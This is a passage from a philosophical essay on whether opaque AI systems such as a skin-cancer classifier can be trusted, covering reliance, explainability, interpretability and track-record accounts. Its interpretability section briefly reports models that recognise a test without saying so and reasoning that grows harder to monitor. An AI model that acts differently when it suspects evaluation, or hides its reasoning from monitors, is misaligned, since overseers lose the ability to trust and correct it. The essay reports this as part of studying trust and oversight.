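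The climber example shows how Nguyen's account differs from simple trust. A doctor with a full waiting room may stop checking the classifier because she has no time, which Ferrario and Loi list among the causes of simple trust. If she then lies awake thinking about the moles she didn't examine, Nguyen's account implies that she is relying on the classifier without trusting it, which seems a better description of her than simple trust.

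A person can trust something in this way and still ask general questions about it. Nguyen imagines Esi, a scientist who studies the failures of human memory and accepts that her own is fallible. Esi still trusts her memory as long as she doesn't question particular memories, such as those of breakfast or of her next appointment. Similarly, the dermatologist could sit on a committee that audits the classifier's error rate every month and still accept each label without question.

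Nguyen also thinks that trust in objects passes Baier's betrayal test. People say that the ground betrayed them in an earthquake, or that their memory is betraying them. A driver whose steering suddenly fails reacts much more sharply than someone who is merely annoyed by a collapsing bookshelf, because she had been using the car almost as a part of herself. Nguyen answers the objection that "betrayal" is a metaphor here by arguing that people must have a reason for choosing this metaphor. They rely on the ground as much after an earthquake as before, so they must have lost something other than reliance.

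This account is persuasive about what the dermatologist would lose if the classifier started to fail, but it doesn't address the complaint of a patient whose melanoma was missed and who wants an apology. Nguyen presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust, alongside trust in people's goodwill or commitments, and doesn't claim that objects deserve moral criticism.

### Trusting people through the machine

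Philip Nickel's later account, from 2022, is about medical AI and does allow for the patient's complaint. A doctor trusts a diagnostic tool when she gives it discretion over something that matters, because she expects that it will do its job and also that it ought to. Nickel calls this *discretionary authority*, a limited power to settle a question, such as whether a mole in an ordinary photograph needs a biopsy. A dermatologist gives the classifier real discretion if she lets its label "benign" settle the question, but very little if she treats the label as one more opinion to consider.

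People say that anything with a function, including a machine, ought to perform it. A smoke alarm ought to go off when there is smoke, though nobody thinks it has promised to. As Durán and Pozzi explain the account, the AI system has no moral obligation itself but is the object of one. Its designers and developers are obliged to make sure it works as intended, and the doctor trusts them "through the AI application".

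One can object that Nickel has not made clear whom or what the doctor trusts. Viehoff suggests that if her anger about a missed melanoma belongs with the engineers, then her trust did too. Margit Sutrop accepted that conclusion in 2019, holding that talk of trust in AI is really about trust or distrust in the people and institutions that develop, deploy and use it.

Durán and Pozzi think systems that learn and adapt pose a difficulty for Sutrop's account, because their makers may be unable to foresee the failure that a user experiences as a breach of trust. This doesn't seem to defeat the account, since people can be trusted to look after things they cannot fully predict, as dog owners are. Likewise, the dermatologist can trust the manufacturer to test the classifier, look out for new kinds of error and warn the clinic about them.

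Nguyen's stronger objection is that climbers deciding whether to use an old rope ask what has happened to that rope, not what its manufacturer intended. Similarly, the dermatologist may trust the manufacturer completely and still doubt the classifier on the day the clinic gets new cameras. She may also think the manufacturer dishonest but accept the labels because an independent laboratory has tested them. Trust in the classifier therefore cannot be reduced to trust in its manufacturer, since either can occur without the other.

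Nickel's account does better here than Sutrop's because it includes both attitudes. The doctor hands a decision to the machine and holds people responsible for whether the machine was fit to make it. Sceptics could accept all of this, though, and describe it as reliance on a machine combined with trust in a company.

### Agency in a weak sense

Other defenders of trust in AI argue that machines have a little of what the sceptics say they lack. Durán and Pozzi discuss three versions of this view.

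In a 2022 paper, Starke and a different group of colleagues use the sociologist Bruno Latour's example of the Berlin key, which is designed so that nobody can take it out of the lock without locking the door. Although the key has no desires, it helps get residents to lock up, and Starke and colleagues count it as an agent in a minimal sense. They think the case for calling an AI system an agent is at least as strong if the system can adapt to its surroundings and influence them. On this view, a doctor can consider a system's reliability, competence and intentions. She would have less reason to trust the classifier's intentions if it discriminated against some patients, and more if people could interpret how it works.

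Durán and Pozzi ask how minimal this agency is, and whether it makes a system responsible for anything. Starke and colleagues can answer that they never credited machines with beliefs or desires. But this answer weakens their case, because nobody would blame a Berlin key for a burglary. If the classifier is an agent only in the sense that the key is, its agency cannot explain how it could be at fault for a missed melanoma. "Intentions" also seems the wrong word when a classifier performs badly for some patients because the developers had too few photographs of similar patients.

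Melvin Chen's 2021 account credits AI systems with "derived intentionality", partly because they are products of human intentional action. It holds that *trust-responsiveness*, "a disposition to prove reliable under the trust of others", makes them fit for trust. In people, this usually means that being trusted gives them a reason to be reliable. For example, a friend may drive more carefully because the car is borrowed. The skin classifier, however, gives the same label whether or not the dermatologist trusts it. Chen's answer is that engineers have to make the system robust enough to justify the trust that people will place in it. That is sound advice, but it means that the engineers, rather than the system, respond to trust.

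Lewis and Marsh (2022) are functionalists who focus on how a system behaves and how others perceive and reason about it, rather than on whether it has a human-like mind. They consider it unjustified human exceptionalism to rule out agency in machines. They also connect a machine's ability to betray people with its purpose and with the possibility of deception. For example, suppose the manufacturer had secretly adjusted the classifier to send extra patients for biopsies at a clinic the manufacturer owned. The dermatologist would have been wrong about the classifier's purpose and could reasonably say she felt betrayed. But the manufacturer would have deceived her, not the classifier. Lewis and Marsh's case is stronger for AI agents that pursue goals over many steps, since such an agent might mislead its users without anyone having designed it to.

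None of these accounts requires the dermatologist to understand how the classifier arrives at a label in order to trust it, though opacity matters indirectly in some of them.

| Account | What it adds to reliance | Whether opacity matters |
|---|---|---|
| Ferrario, Loi and Viganò | The user stops monitoring the system, and in paradigmatic trust also believes it is trustworthy | Only if it prevents people from justifying that belief |
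| Nguyen | The user stops questioning whether the system will perform | No |
| Nickel (2022) | The user gives the system discretion and expects it to work as it ought to | Only if it prevents the makers from ensuring that the system works |
| Sutrop | Trust in the people and institutions behind the system | Only if it prevents them from doing their part |
| Starke and colleagues | Minimal agency, so that the user can consider the system's intentions | Yes, since interpretability is a reason to trust those intentions |
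| Chen | A disposition to prove reliable when people trust it | Not if engineers can make the system robust anyway |
| Lewis and Marsh | Behaviour that leads others to treat the system as an agent with a purpose | Hidden goals matter more than hidden computations |

### Explanations and the end of checking

Companies and regulators often want AI systems to be both explainable and trusted, and commonly assume that explanations will produce trust. These aims conflict if trusting a system means no longer checking it. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* uses Nguyen's account to describe this conflict. An explanation can improve the dermatologist's decision only if she studies it and is prepared to reject the classifier's label because of it. But to trust the classifier, she has to put questions about its reliability out of her mind, and she cannot take both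 attitudes to the same label.

One of the paper's characters is Zoe, a clinician who helps develop a prescribing tool by contributing her own experience. If she believes the tool suits her needs, she is more likely to stop questioning it. Its explanations might still help investigators work out what went wrong after an accident, or help patients challenge a decision, but they would not help Zoe catch the error beforehand. Catching errors is a large part of why people want a clinician to supervise the tool.

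People can question a system in general without questioning each output, as Esi does with her memory, so the conflict is narrower than it looks. A clinic could examine the classifier once a month with every available technique, and its doctors could accept individual labels between examinations. But nobody would catch an error on the day it happened.

Ferrario and Loi argue that explainability fosters trust only if it supports a justified belief that the system is trustworthy and that belief leads people to monitor the system less. They doubt that explanations do this for a doctor's own trust in an AI system. Tests on many cases measure reliability directly, with or without explanations. It would be a mistake to have more confidence in an explainable model that had passed a few tests than in an opaque one that had succeeded on many more, and more varied, cases. And a doctor who studies the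 explanation of a label is monitoring the system, so to that extent she isn't trusting it.

Explanations may also help developers find faults before they release a system, and a patient who heard that developers had done this might reasonably feel reassured. Ferrario and Loi reply that tests of the corrected system, rather than the explanations, would justify the patient's trust, and that the developers could have found the faults by some other method.

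They think explanations are more likely to support a different kind of trust, the trust that patients have in a doctor and an AI system working together. In their example, a dermatologist and a classifier disagree about whether a lesion is cancerous. The dermatologist hesitates to overrule the classifier because it is more accurate on average than doctors with similar experience. The dermatologist then looks at an image showing which pixels contributed most to the classifier's output and sees that they are far from the lesion. The dermatologist decides to ignore the output because it probably depends on something irrelevant.

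In this case patients can trust the pair more because the doctor does not trust the classifier completely. Ferrario and Loi describe an apparent paradox in which the public can trust AI only if it can trust some users of AI not to trust the technology fully. The paradox disappears once we distinguish the public's trust in the pair from the doctor's trust in the machine. *Attitudinal Tensions* also mentions having different parties do the trusting and the deliberating as a possible solution.

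This works only if explanations help doctors tell good outputs from bad ones. Ferrario and Loi give general arguments that they do, and call for experiments. Their example favours their case because the image reveals an obvious mistake. If the highlighted pixels had been on the lesion, the image would not have shown whether the network had interpreted them correctly. A doctor who took it as confirmation might have accepted a wrong label with more confidence.

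They add that the public can use explainability as a rough substitute for evidence of how accurate a particular doctor is with a particular system. That accuracy is hard to test, and hospitals are unlikely to publish the results. But if explanations sometimes make doctors overconfident, explainability would be a poor substitute.

### Choosing a concept of trust

The phrase "betrayed by the ground" sounds odd to many philosophers, but not to Nguyen. A disagreement that depends on how such phrases sound is unlikely to be resolved. Viehoff instead asks which concept of trust would be best for people to have. This approach, called conceptual engineering, treats concepts as tools that people can redesign. Astronomers did something similar in 2006, when they adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto.

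Viehoff proposes that a concept of trust should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people act and cooperate as they do, fit the emotions they have when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. The last requirement comes from Katherine Hawley, who pointed out that not trusting someone doesn't always mean distrusting them. For example, a patient neither trusts nor distrusts her dermatologist to fix her car.

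Accounts that restrict trust to agents highlight that trusting people can motivate them to do what one hopes, while an account like Nguyen's focuses on what one can safely stop checking. Both matter in practice. Nguyen's account can also explain distrust as a disposition to keep questioning whether something will perform. Viehoff concludes that either concept would do if everyone used the same one and knew which it was.

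Viehoff argues that the requirement about emotions need not favour agents. A phone cannot literally betray anyone, but many failures of trust between people are not betrayals either, and a violinist whose bow fails mid-concert feels something worse than disappointment. Viehoff suggests that such cases all involve the sudden reversal of an expectation. That seems too weak to distinguish trust from reliance, since Kant's neighbours, who only relied on him, would also have been surprised if he had slept in.

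People do not all use the same concept of trust. They may call a classifier trustworthy because it works well and then, without noticing, treat it as something that can share the blame. Ryan and Al both warn against this. Viehoff doubts that the confusion is common. He cites research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman in which people who thought they could assess the trustworthiness of AI agents were no more likely to hold those agents fully morally responsible.

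Viehoff also argues that the sceptics have overlooked a drawback of their position. If machines are not the kind of thing people can trust, then people can't distrust them either, and can only decline to rely on them. This matters most when a large company imposes a system that is hard to understand and hard to avoid. Suppose a patient has darker skin than almost anyone in the photographs used to build the skin classifier, and there is no other clinic nearby. She can't decline to rely on the classifier without giving up treatment, but she can say that she distrusts it, a complaint that might push the manufacturer to improve it. Viehoff compares this to "therapeutic trust", in which someone trusts a person who hasn't yet earned it, hoping that they will live up to that trust.

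The patient could instead say that the manufacturer has let her down, as Bryson would presumably prefer. But she may not know who the manufacturer is, or which of several companies is at fault, whereas she can immediately say "I distrust this machine." Viehoff admits that the effects of changing how people use a concept are hard to predict.

The argument also requires "trust" to keep some of its moral force. If trusting a machine meant only that people had stopped checking it, distrusting it would mean only that they were still checking it, and the manufacturer could ignore their distrust. Viehoff therefore sees some advantage in a moderate account like Nickel's, in which people can trust machines and there is still something the machines ought to do.

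Zanotti and colleagues also start from what a concept is for, and use this to defend the phrase "trustworthy AI". The European guidelines that popularised it set out seven requirements, and accuracy falls under just one, "technical robustness and safety". Others concern privacy, human oversight, fairness and accountability. If officials replaced "trustworthy" with "reliable", as Ryan recommends, the phrase would no longer cover most of these requirements.

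Zanotti and colleagues treat trust in AI systems and trust in people as two separate notions with a common core. Both require more than reliability, and both help people act when they are vulnerable. Someone climbing a rickety ladder can't be certain that the colleague holding it will hold on. But the colleague has a moral obligation not to let go on purpose, and this gives the climber a kind of guarantee. Zanotti and colleagues think that ethical constraints built into an AI system can give its users a guarantee too.

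One of their examples is an algorithm that detects skin cancer very well in testing but works much worse on dark skin, as some real algorithms have. It is not the best example for their purpose, because an algorithm that misses cancers in dark-skinned patients is unreliable for those patients, and better testing would reveal it. Their case is stronger for faults that no accuracy test could find, such as developers using patients' photographs without permission or a clinic forbidding its doctors to overrule the algorithm's label.

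The comparison with Jessie is also weak in one respect, because Jessie personally has the obligation. Building a fairness constraint into a classifier doesn't oblige anyone to keep it there. Users have a guarantee only if the manufacturer or the clinic has a duty to maintain the constraint, and a view that requires such a duty is close to Nickel's.

So "trustworthy AI" can be a sensible, if imprecise, label for a set of demands on the people who make and use AI systems. *The epistemologies of trust*, which grew out of discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, argues that people interpret the phrase through four worldviews. For instance, some people want measurements, while others are concerned about who holds power over whom. A clinic that buys a "trustworthy" classifier still has to ask which of the seven requirements the seller has checked, and on which patients.

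## The argument that opacity rules out trust

On most of the accounts of trust that can apply to machines, the dermatologist can trust the skin classifier without understanding it, as long as she has some other good reason to think it trustworthy. People who say that nobody can trust a black box usually think there is no other good reason. Their argument has this general form:

1. Trust in a system is warranted only if there is good evidence that the system has a certain property.
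2. People can get this evidence only by understanding how the system arrives at its outputs.
3. Nobody understands how an opaque system arrives at its outputs.
4. So trust in an opaque system is never warranted.

Writers disagree about the property. Some say the system must be predictable, others that it must serve the interests of the person who trusts it, and others that somebody must be able to answer for it. But they all need the second step, which is the one their opponents dispute. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends the philosopher Baron against Fan. Baron thinks a sound record of past performance can justify trust in an AI system that nobody can explain, while Fan thinks opacity disqualifies such a system.

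### Predicting what nobody understands

Mark Bailey's 2023 Scientific American essay *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works* starts from the claim that trust depends on being able to anticipate what others will do. Bailey imagines a self-driving car that must either hit a child who has run into the road or swerve and perhaps injure its passengers. A human driver could explain the choice afterwards, but nobody can explain the car's choice by looking through its trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network). Bailey concludes that AI isn't predictable enough to trust.

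Predicting what a system will output is different from predicting whether the output will be right. The dermatologist cannot predict which label the classifier will give to a difficult mole, and she would have no use for it if she could. She needs to predict whether the label will be correct, and she can do this from the classifier's record on thousands of earlier moles, without knowing anything about its parameters.

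But a record is a good guide only to cases like the ones in it. Someone who knows how a mercury thermometer works can predict that it will be useless in cold that freezes mercury, which nobody could tell from a list of readings taken in warm rooms. Similarly, an engineer who knew what the classifier's labels depended on might foresee that the clinic's new cameras would cause trouble, while the doctors would have to find out by testing. So understanding helps most when testing is hardest. The classifier can be tested on thousands of moles that laboratories have identified as malignant or benign, but children seldom run in front of self-driving cars, and collecting more examples would put children in danger. Bailey's argument is therefore much stronger for the car than for the classifier.

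Bailey adds that people expect others to behave as they should, and that AI systems, unlike people, do not adjust to ethical norms or to how others perceive them. The classifier does not adjust in these ways, but it still wouldn't if everyone understood it perfectly. Bailey's claim is less true of the AI agents that developers now train to follow written rules of conduct.

### Evidence that a system serves the patient

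A system could be perfectly predictable and still not work in its user's interests. Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, holds that A trusts B to do X only if A has good reason to believe that B is competent to do X and would act on A's behalf. Suppose an investor gives money to a broker who knows that the investor cares about climate change but puts the money into coal. The investor may get an excellent return and still feel betrayed. Knowing that the broker makes money for clients is not enough, because how and why the broker does it also matter.

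Von Eschenbach applies this to Deep Patient, a neural network that researchers trained on twelve years of medical records from 700,000 patients. It predicted diseases such as diabetes, schizophrenia and cancer better than simpler algorithms or people did, but the researchers could not explain how it did so. In von Eschenbach's view, they had evidence that it was competent but none that it worked in a way consistent with patients' interests.

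Von Eschenbach asks only for the reasons behind a particular decision. This does not require tracing every computation, just as people trust their doctors without inspecting the doctors' brains. A person's reasons include motives. If the skin classifier has no motives, inspecting it will not reveal any, but it might reveal that the labels depend on something they should not, such as an ink ring or the colour of the patient's skin.

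That is a serious worry, but it can be investigated without understanding the system. One of von Eschenbach's own examples is COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts use to predict whether offenders will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compared the program's scores with what defendants later did, and reported that it wrongly rated black defendants as high risk much more often than white ones. Von Eschenbach notes that later analysts questioned the conclusion about racial bias and raised other concerns. A clinic could make a similar comparison of the classifier's errors on light and dark skin. But such tests find a problem only if someone thinks of the right comparison. A clinic that never thought about ink would not compare marked moles with unmarked ones, whereas a good explanation of a single label might alert it to the ink.

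Von Eschenbach argues that patients can trust the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines that produces a diagnosis, and he does not conclude that hospitals should give up black boxes. The patient trusts the doctor, who trusts the technician, who "presumably can understand" the explanations that software provides. This may accurately describe what patients do, but it is unclear why the technician should trust the classifier. If nobody understands it, the technician has only test results and partial explanations. Either these are enough to justify trust, in which case trust does not require understanding, or they are not, and the doctor and the patient have no better reason to trust the classifier.

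Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, describe a similar chain in medicine and argue that opacity directly undermines the clinician's grounds for trusting the system. They add that an explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, meaning it sounds right but does not match what the system did. A doctor who believed such an explanation could be worse off than one who had no explanation.

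### Nobody to answer for the result

Scientists depend on each other for work they cannot check themselves. A biologist who works with a statistician may be unable to redo the statistics, and perhaps neither understands how the microscope works. Koskinen (2023) writes in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that most philosophers who study this think research needs trust in a demanding sense, the kind that colleagues could betray by faking or neglecting their work. She calls this the necessary trust view. Scientists limit the risk with peer review, training and written records, but they also have to trust the people who review the work and keep the records.

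On this view, people who use an instrument they do not understand depend on other people. A biologist using a microscope trusts its designers, who know how it works and can take responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that essentially opaque AI does not allow this kind of trust, because the system cannot take responsibility for anything and no human understands it well enough to take full responsibility for it. She concludes that scientists who use such systems rely on them blindly.

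The responsibility she has in mind includes value judgements. A classifier that labels more moles "malignant" will miss fewer melanomas but lead to surgery for more healthy patients. The developers can choose an overall balance and defend it. But if the balance is different for some unusual kind of mole, nobody chose it, and perhaps nobody knows about it.

Koskinen cites a 2018 experiment by Brown and colleagues to show how strange the mistakes of such systems can be. They designed a small, round, psychedelic-looking patch that people could print and put in a scene. When the patch was in view, image classifiers labelled the scene a toaster, whatever else was in it. The researchers suspected that the networks had learned to pick out the most conspicuous object, and that the patch was more conspicuous than any real object, but the reason it worked was not entirely clear.

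Koskinen considers whether a scientist and an AI system could together count as a single agent, with the scientist answering for it. Ronald Giere held that a telescope and its staff can together produce knowledge, but that only the staff are agents. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow that a person and an instrument can form one agent if the person can monitor the instrument, which is difficult if the instrument is opaque. Andy Clark does not require monitoring, but Koskinen thinks that anyone who adopts Clark's view to accommodate opaque AI has to give up the necessary trust view.

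"Blind" is a misleading word for the situation Koskinen describes, because scientists test these systems in many ways, and she agrees that the tests provide some evidence about reliability. She objects that relying on a system is not the kind of trust that scientific collaboration requires. Her argument is therefore narrower than the claim that nobody can trust a black box. A dermatologist who wants to know whether a label is likely to be right can accept Koskinen's argument and still use the test results.

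### Human experts and their hidden reasoning

If trust always required an explanation, people would have to stop trusting most experts. Ross (2022), in *AI and the expert*, points out that families evacuate when forecasters warn of a hurricane, even though they cannot follow the forecasters' reasoning. A doctor could make a diagnosis fully transparent to a patient only by giving the patient something like a medical education. Ross thinks people are right to defer to these experts, and that they want transparency mainly as a sign of trustworthiness. If they can establish in some other way that an AI system is trustworthy, it may be ethical to use it even though it is opaque.

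Ross does not think this excuses every use. An opaque hiring system might in effect judge applicants by race by combining their postcodes and universities, even if its developers had removed race from the data. But in areas such as medicine and farming, refusing to use a good system because it is opaque also harms the people who would have benefited from it.

Other doctors can follow a doctor's reasoning even if patients can't. The patient's ignorance does no harm because those better-informed people could object, but nobody understands the skin classifier well enough to do the same.

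Expert intuition is a closer comparison. A dermatologist may recognise melanomas at a glance but be unable to say how. Her colleagues then have only her training, her record and the laboratory's results to go on. If this is enough for them to trust her, trust does not always require an explanation of how a diagnosis is reached. This supports Mitchell's 2025 conclusion that the opacity of AI "should not entirely prevent us from trusting it", though Mitchell leaves open whether there are other obstacles to trust.

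The same record still justifies less confidence in the classifier than in the dermatologist, because her colleagues know a great deal about how human beings see, tire and make mistakes. They can be sure, without testing her, that a colourful sticker next to a mole will not make her call it a toaster. They lack this background knowledge about the classifier, so they need to test it under a wider range of conditions before they can be as confident in it.

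The philosopher Uwe Peters has used the opacity of human minds to argue against Koskinen in a series of exchanges. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. Asked for her reasons, she points to amyloid plaques (clumps of protein) in a particular region, and says that she trained on thousands of scans and that all her previous classifications were highly accurate. These are good reasons to accept the diagnosis, but they don't fully describe what happened in her brain, and something irrelevant may have influenced her without her knowledge.

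Peters argues that Koskinen faces a dilemma. If a scientist has to reveal everything that led to a conclusion before others may trust it, nobody may trust any scientist. If reasons like the neuroradiologist's are enough, an AI system with good explanation software could provide similar ones. The software can highlight part of the scan, and the developers can report how they trained the system and how accurate it is.

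Peters quotes Koskinen's answer that scientists can give others what they need to judge whether a conclusion is valid, while explanation software offers only rationalisations after the fact. Peters replies that researchers can test those rationalisations, for example by covering the highlighted part of an image to see whether the output changes, or by checking whether several explanation methods pick out the same features. No single method is foolproof, but agreement between them is evidence. Peters does not think tested reliability is sufficient, and argues that developers should also work with scientific experts, keep monitoring the system, and provide explanations that are sufficiently faithful to what the system does. Peters admits that current methods may need much improvement.

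Peters's case seems strongest where human experts can check the reason independently. Other neuroradiologists can look at the plaques and see that they support the diagnosis, whatever caused their colleague to make it. They can do the same if the software highlights those plaques. But if a network finds signs of disease in a region where no expert sees anything unusual, highlighting that region only shows them where the network found something. It gives them no independent reason to believe the diagnosis, so they have to rely on the network's record.

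Peters and Koskinen also disagree about responsibility. Peters worries that developers could use Koskinen's view as an excuse, saying that they cannot be responsible for a system nobody understands. Koskinen replies that developers are morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for making a tool whose workings they cannot vouch for. Her answer seems right about blame, since releasing something one does not understand can itself be negligent. Peters would also hold developers responsible for whether the outputs are accurate and well supported, because they choose the training data, test the system and remove features that should not matter. Peters suggests, too, that trust comes in degrees, so research based on AI could deserve somewhat less trust than research by people alone.

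A hospital can avoid part of this dispute by giving the classifier a smaller role. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues that the decision is what people need to be able to explain, and that they can do so even when an opaque system has helped them. If the dermatologist treats a "malignant" label as a reason to look again and then finds an irregular border herself, she can explain why she ordered a biopsy. She can't give that kind of explanation if she only checks the classifier's outputs before passing them on.

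### Reasons that change later conduct

People often explain their actions with reasons that played no part in them. In an experiment by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most did not notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Several philosophers conclude from such experiments that human decisions are as opaque as those of AI systems, and that explanations of AI decisions don't need to be more accurate than the explanations people give for their own.

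Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, rejects this conclusion. When people give a reason for a past decision, they also commit themselves to acting on that reason in future, and others will criticise them if they don't. Suppose a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. Even if this was not the real cause, she now has a motive to treat experience as important with the next applicant, and her colleagues can hold her to it. Over time, her stated reason starts to help determine her decisions.

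Explanation software such as LIME has no such effect, because it does not change the network it describes. Peters imagines a system that predicts whether convicts will reoffend, in a place where age and ethnicity are correlated. The software may report that a prediction depended on the person's age when it actually depended on ethnicity. The report will stay wrong until a programmer notices, whereas a judge who gave age as the reason would at least try to base later decisions on age.

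Some experimental evidence supports Peters's view of people. In follow-up studies, participants who had given reasons for choosing the wrong face later preferred it when they saw the pair again. Strandberg and colleagues misled participants about which answers they had given to political questions. Many accepted the false answer, and the change in their opinions was still there a week later, especially among those who had argued for it.

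These results show that giving a reason can change what people do later, but not how reliably it does. Peters also argues that people must be fairly consistent because others rarely accuse them of inconsistency. This is weak evidence, since few people see enough of a recruiter's decisions to compare them. Peters knew of no study that directly tested whether human reasons predict human decisions better than explanation software predicts a network's decisions. A recruiter's commitment to do better next time also does not help an applicant already rejected for a reason other than the one given.

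Peters's two arguments are compatible. The paper against Koskinen denies that trust requires full transparency, and the earlier paper claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than machines. But the earlier argument also helps Koskinen, because if a scientist's stated criteria bind her in future, asking for them has a point even if they misdescribe her past thinking.

Systems that state their own reasons are a different case. A large language model (the kind of network behind chatbots) can write out its reasoning before it answers, and that text becomes part of the input for the answer. Its stated reasons can therefore influence what it does, at least within one conversation. Warwick Business School suggests that such behaviour may matter more for practical trust than a system's inner workings. People trust each other because they can justify themselves, respond to criticism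 and stay consistent, and AI systems might learn to do something similar. Researchers can test consistency by giving a system many cases that differ only in the feature it cites, but a system that gives consistent reasons could still omit the most important factor.

### When an explanation exists but nobody finds it

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, treat an explanation as something that two parties have to search for, whereas the debate so far assumes that a system or an expert either has one or lacks one. Their example is an engineer who wants to explain to a doctor how a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees, reaches a diagnosis. A good way to start would be to compare it to asking for second opinions, which doctors already know about. But the engineer may not think of this, and may begin with the mathematics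 and run out of time.

In the model, each party's knowledge is a network of concepts, with links between those that fit together. Only the explainer knows the concept to be explained. To succeed, the explainer has to find a concept that both parties know and that links to the new one. The explainer tries concepts one at a time, and each try takes effort. Truong and colleagues assume that everything else is ideal. Both parties are honest and rational and gain equally from success, they communicate perfectly, and the listener accepts any chain of links, however long.

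They even assume that every concept the explainer has is linked to every other, so that any shared concept will do. If the explainer has $N_R$ concepts and shares $N_K$ of them with the listener, the expected number of tries is

$$E(T) = \frac{N_R}{N_K + 1}$$

If the explainer has 300 concepts and the listener shares only one, the explainer can expect to need 150 tries to find it. With ten shared concepts, the expected number of tries to find one falls to about 27, and with thirty it falls to about ten. If the explainer knows ten times as much and the overlap stays the same, the search takes ten times as long. So, other things being equal, greater expertise makes a system harder to learn from.

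The parties do not know how many concepts they share, and each failed explanation is evidence that they share few. Suppose they start out treating every amount of overlap as equally likely. The first concept they try then has a one in two chance of working. After one failure, the chance for the next is about one in three, and after nine failures it is about one in eleven. If a successful explanation is worth the effort of ten tries, it is now rational to give up. But if they share ten of the explainer's 300 concepts, the first nine tries will all fail nearly three times out of four, and two ideal reasoners will then stop even though a successful explanation exists. Parties who were confident from the start that they shared some concepts would keep trying longer.

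Truong and colleagues say that these conditions are the most favourable possible, because real knowledge has fewer links and is harder to search. But their explainer gets less feedback than a real one. When an explanation fails, it learns only that the overlap is probably small, whereas a patient can tell a doctor where to look by saying "I don't follow that, but I do know about card games". Good questions from the listener could shorten the search considerably, and the model does not show by how much.

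If an explanation fails, the user has to reject the system's output or accept it on trust. So trust is "inevitable" only for people who want to use outputs that haven't been successfully explained to them. Truong and colleagues still consider trust worse than understanding. Someone who accepts a diagnosis on trust cannot adapt it to a new case or teach the reasoning to anyone else. But they see one advantage in trust, since it lets people accept facts that don't yet connect to anything they already know.

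Under the model, people need trust most where explanation has failed, so the evidence for trusting a system must come from elsewhere. This reverses the usual advice that developers should explain their systems so that people will trust them. Truong and colleagues recommend that AI systems build a record that others can verify in a particular field, as calculators have in arithmetic. They also warn that a language model can produce a convincing but false explanation, and that people who accept it may ask for fewer explanations in future.

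The skin classifier does not quite fit this model of explanation, in which the explainer has a path of concepts leading to the conclusion and only needs to connect it to what the listener knows. Nobody has such a path for the classifier's labels, so the explanation fails before there is anything to connect. Whether this will always be so depends on what researchers can find out about neural networks.

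### How opaque current systems are

Developers can read every number in a neural network but cannot tell from the numbers what the network is doing. Interpretability researchers try to find out. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has an interpretability team that originally hoped to explain networks completely by breaking them down into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. Complete explanations have proved difficult to get. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within about eighteen months. Google DeepMind's team had reported a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

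Researchers are having more success translating a network's internal activity into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model. One copy learns to describe in words a long list of numbers that represents the original model's internal activity at some point. The other learns to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have contained a lot of information about the numbers.

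Some sentences in the description may still be false. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked important findings by other methods. They used the technique to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

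Some researchers are more optimistic that neural networks can be fully understood. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes that most neurons (the small units that make up a network) in even the largest models are now understandable. Researchers had long thought that networks store unrelated concepts in the same neuron, partly because a neuron in an early image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this largely to flaws in the design of early networks and to poor tools. With ordinary improvements to the design, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer of an image network were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

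Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is different from knowing how thousands of them combine to produce a label, as Creel's distinction between the parts of a program and its overall rules suggests. But the skin classifier is also an image network, and results like this make it risky to assume that such networks are opaque in principle. Koskinen's argument relies on essential opacity, which would remain however much people learned about the networks. Interpretability research supports only the weaker claim that nobody can yet give a complete account of large networks.

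Progress on reading a model's internal activity matters more as its written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These reports and the unspoken suspicions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found are good evidence that a language model's stated reasons can omit something that affected its behaviour. They do not show how often this happens, or whether it happens as often in medical diagnosis as in safety tests.

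A doctor who asks a language model why it suggested a diagnosis will get a fluent answer that may not be the real explanation. If the answer cites a blood test result, the hospital can change that result in a set of test cases and see whether the diagnosis changes. If it doesn't, the diagnosis probably didn't depend on the blood test.

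## Value-based trust: the case for judging by results

A hospital can learn about a model from its outputs, without looking inside it, by changing a blood test result and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Defenders of value-based trust think outputs can also justify trusting a system, as long as someone has compared enough of them with the truth. On their view, the dermatologist can trust the skin classifier if acting on its labels has proved good for patients, even if nobody ever finds out how it works.

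The position has four steps:

1. People use or test the system on many cases.
2. They compare its outputs with the truth, which they find out in some other way, such as by sending the mole to a laboratory.
3. They judge how much the results are worth to patients.
4. They trust the system more as good results accumulate, and less if the results get worse.

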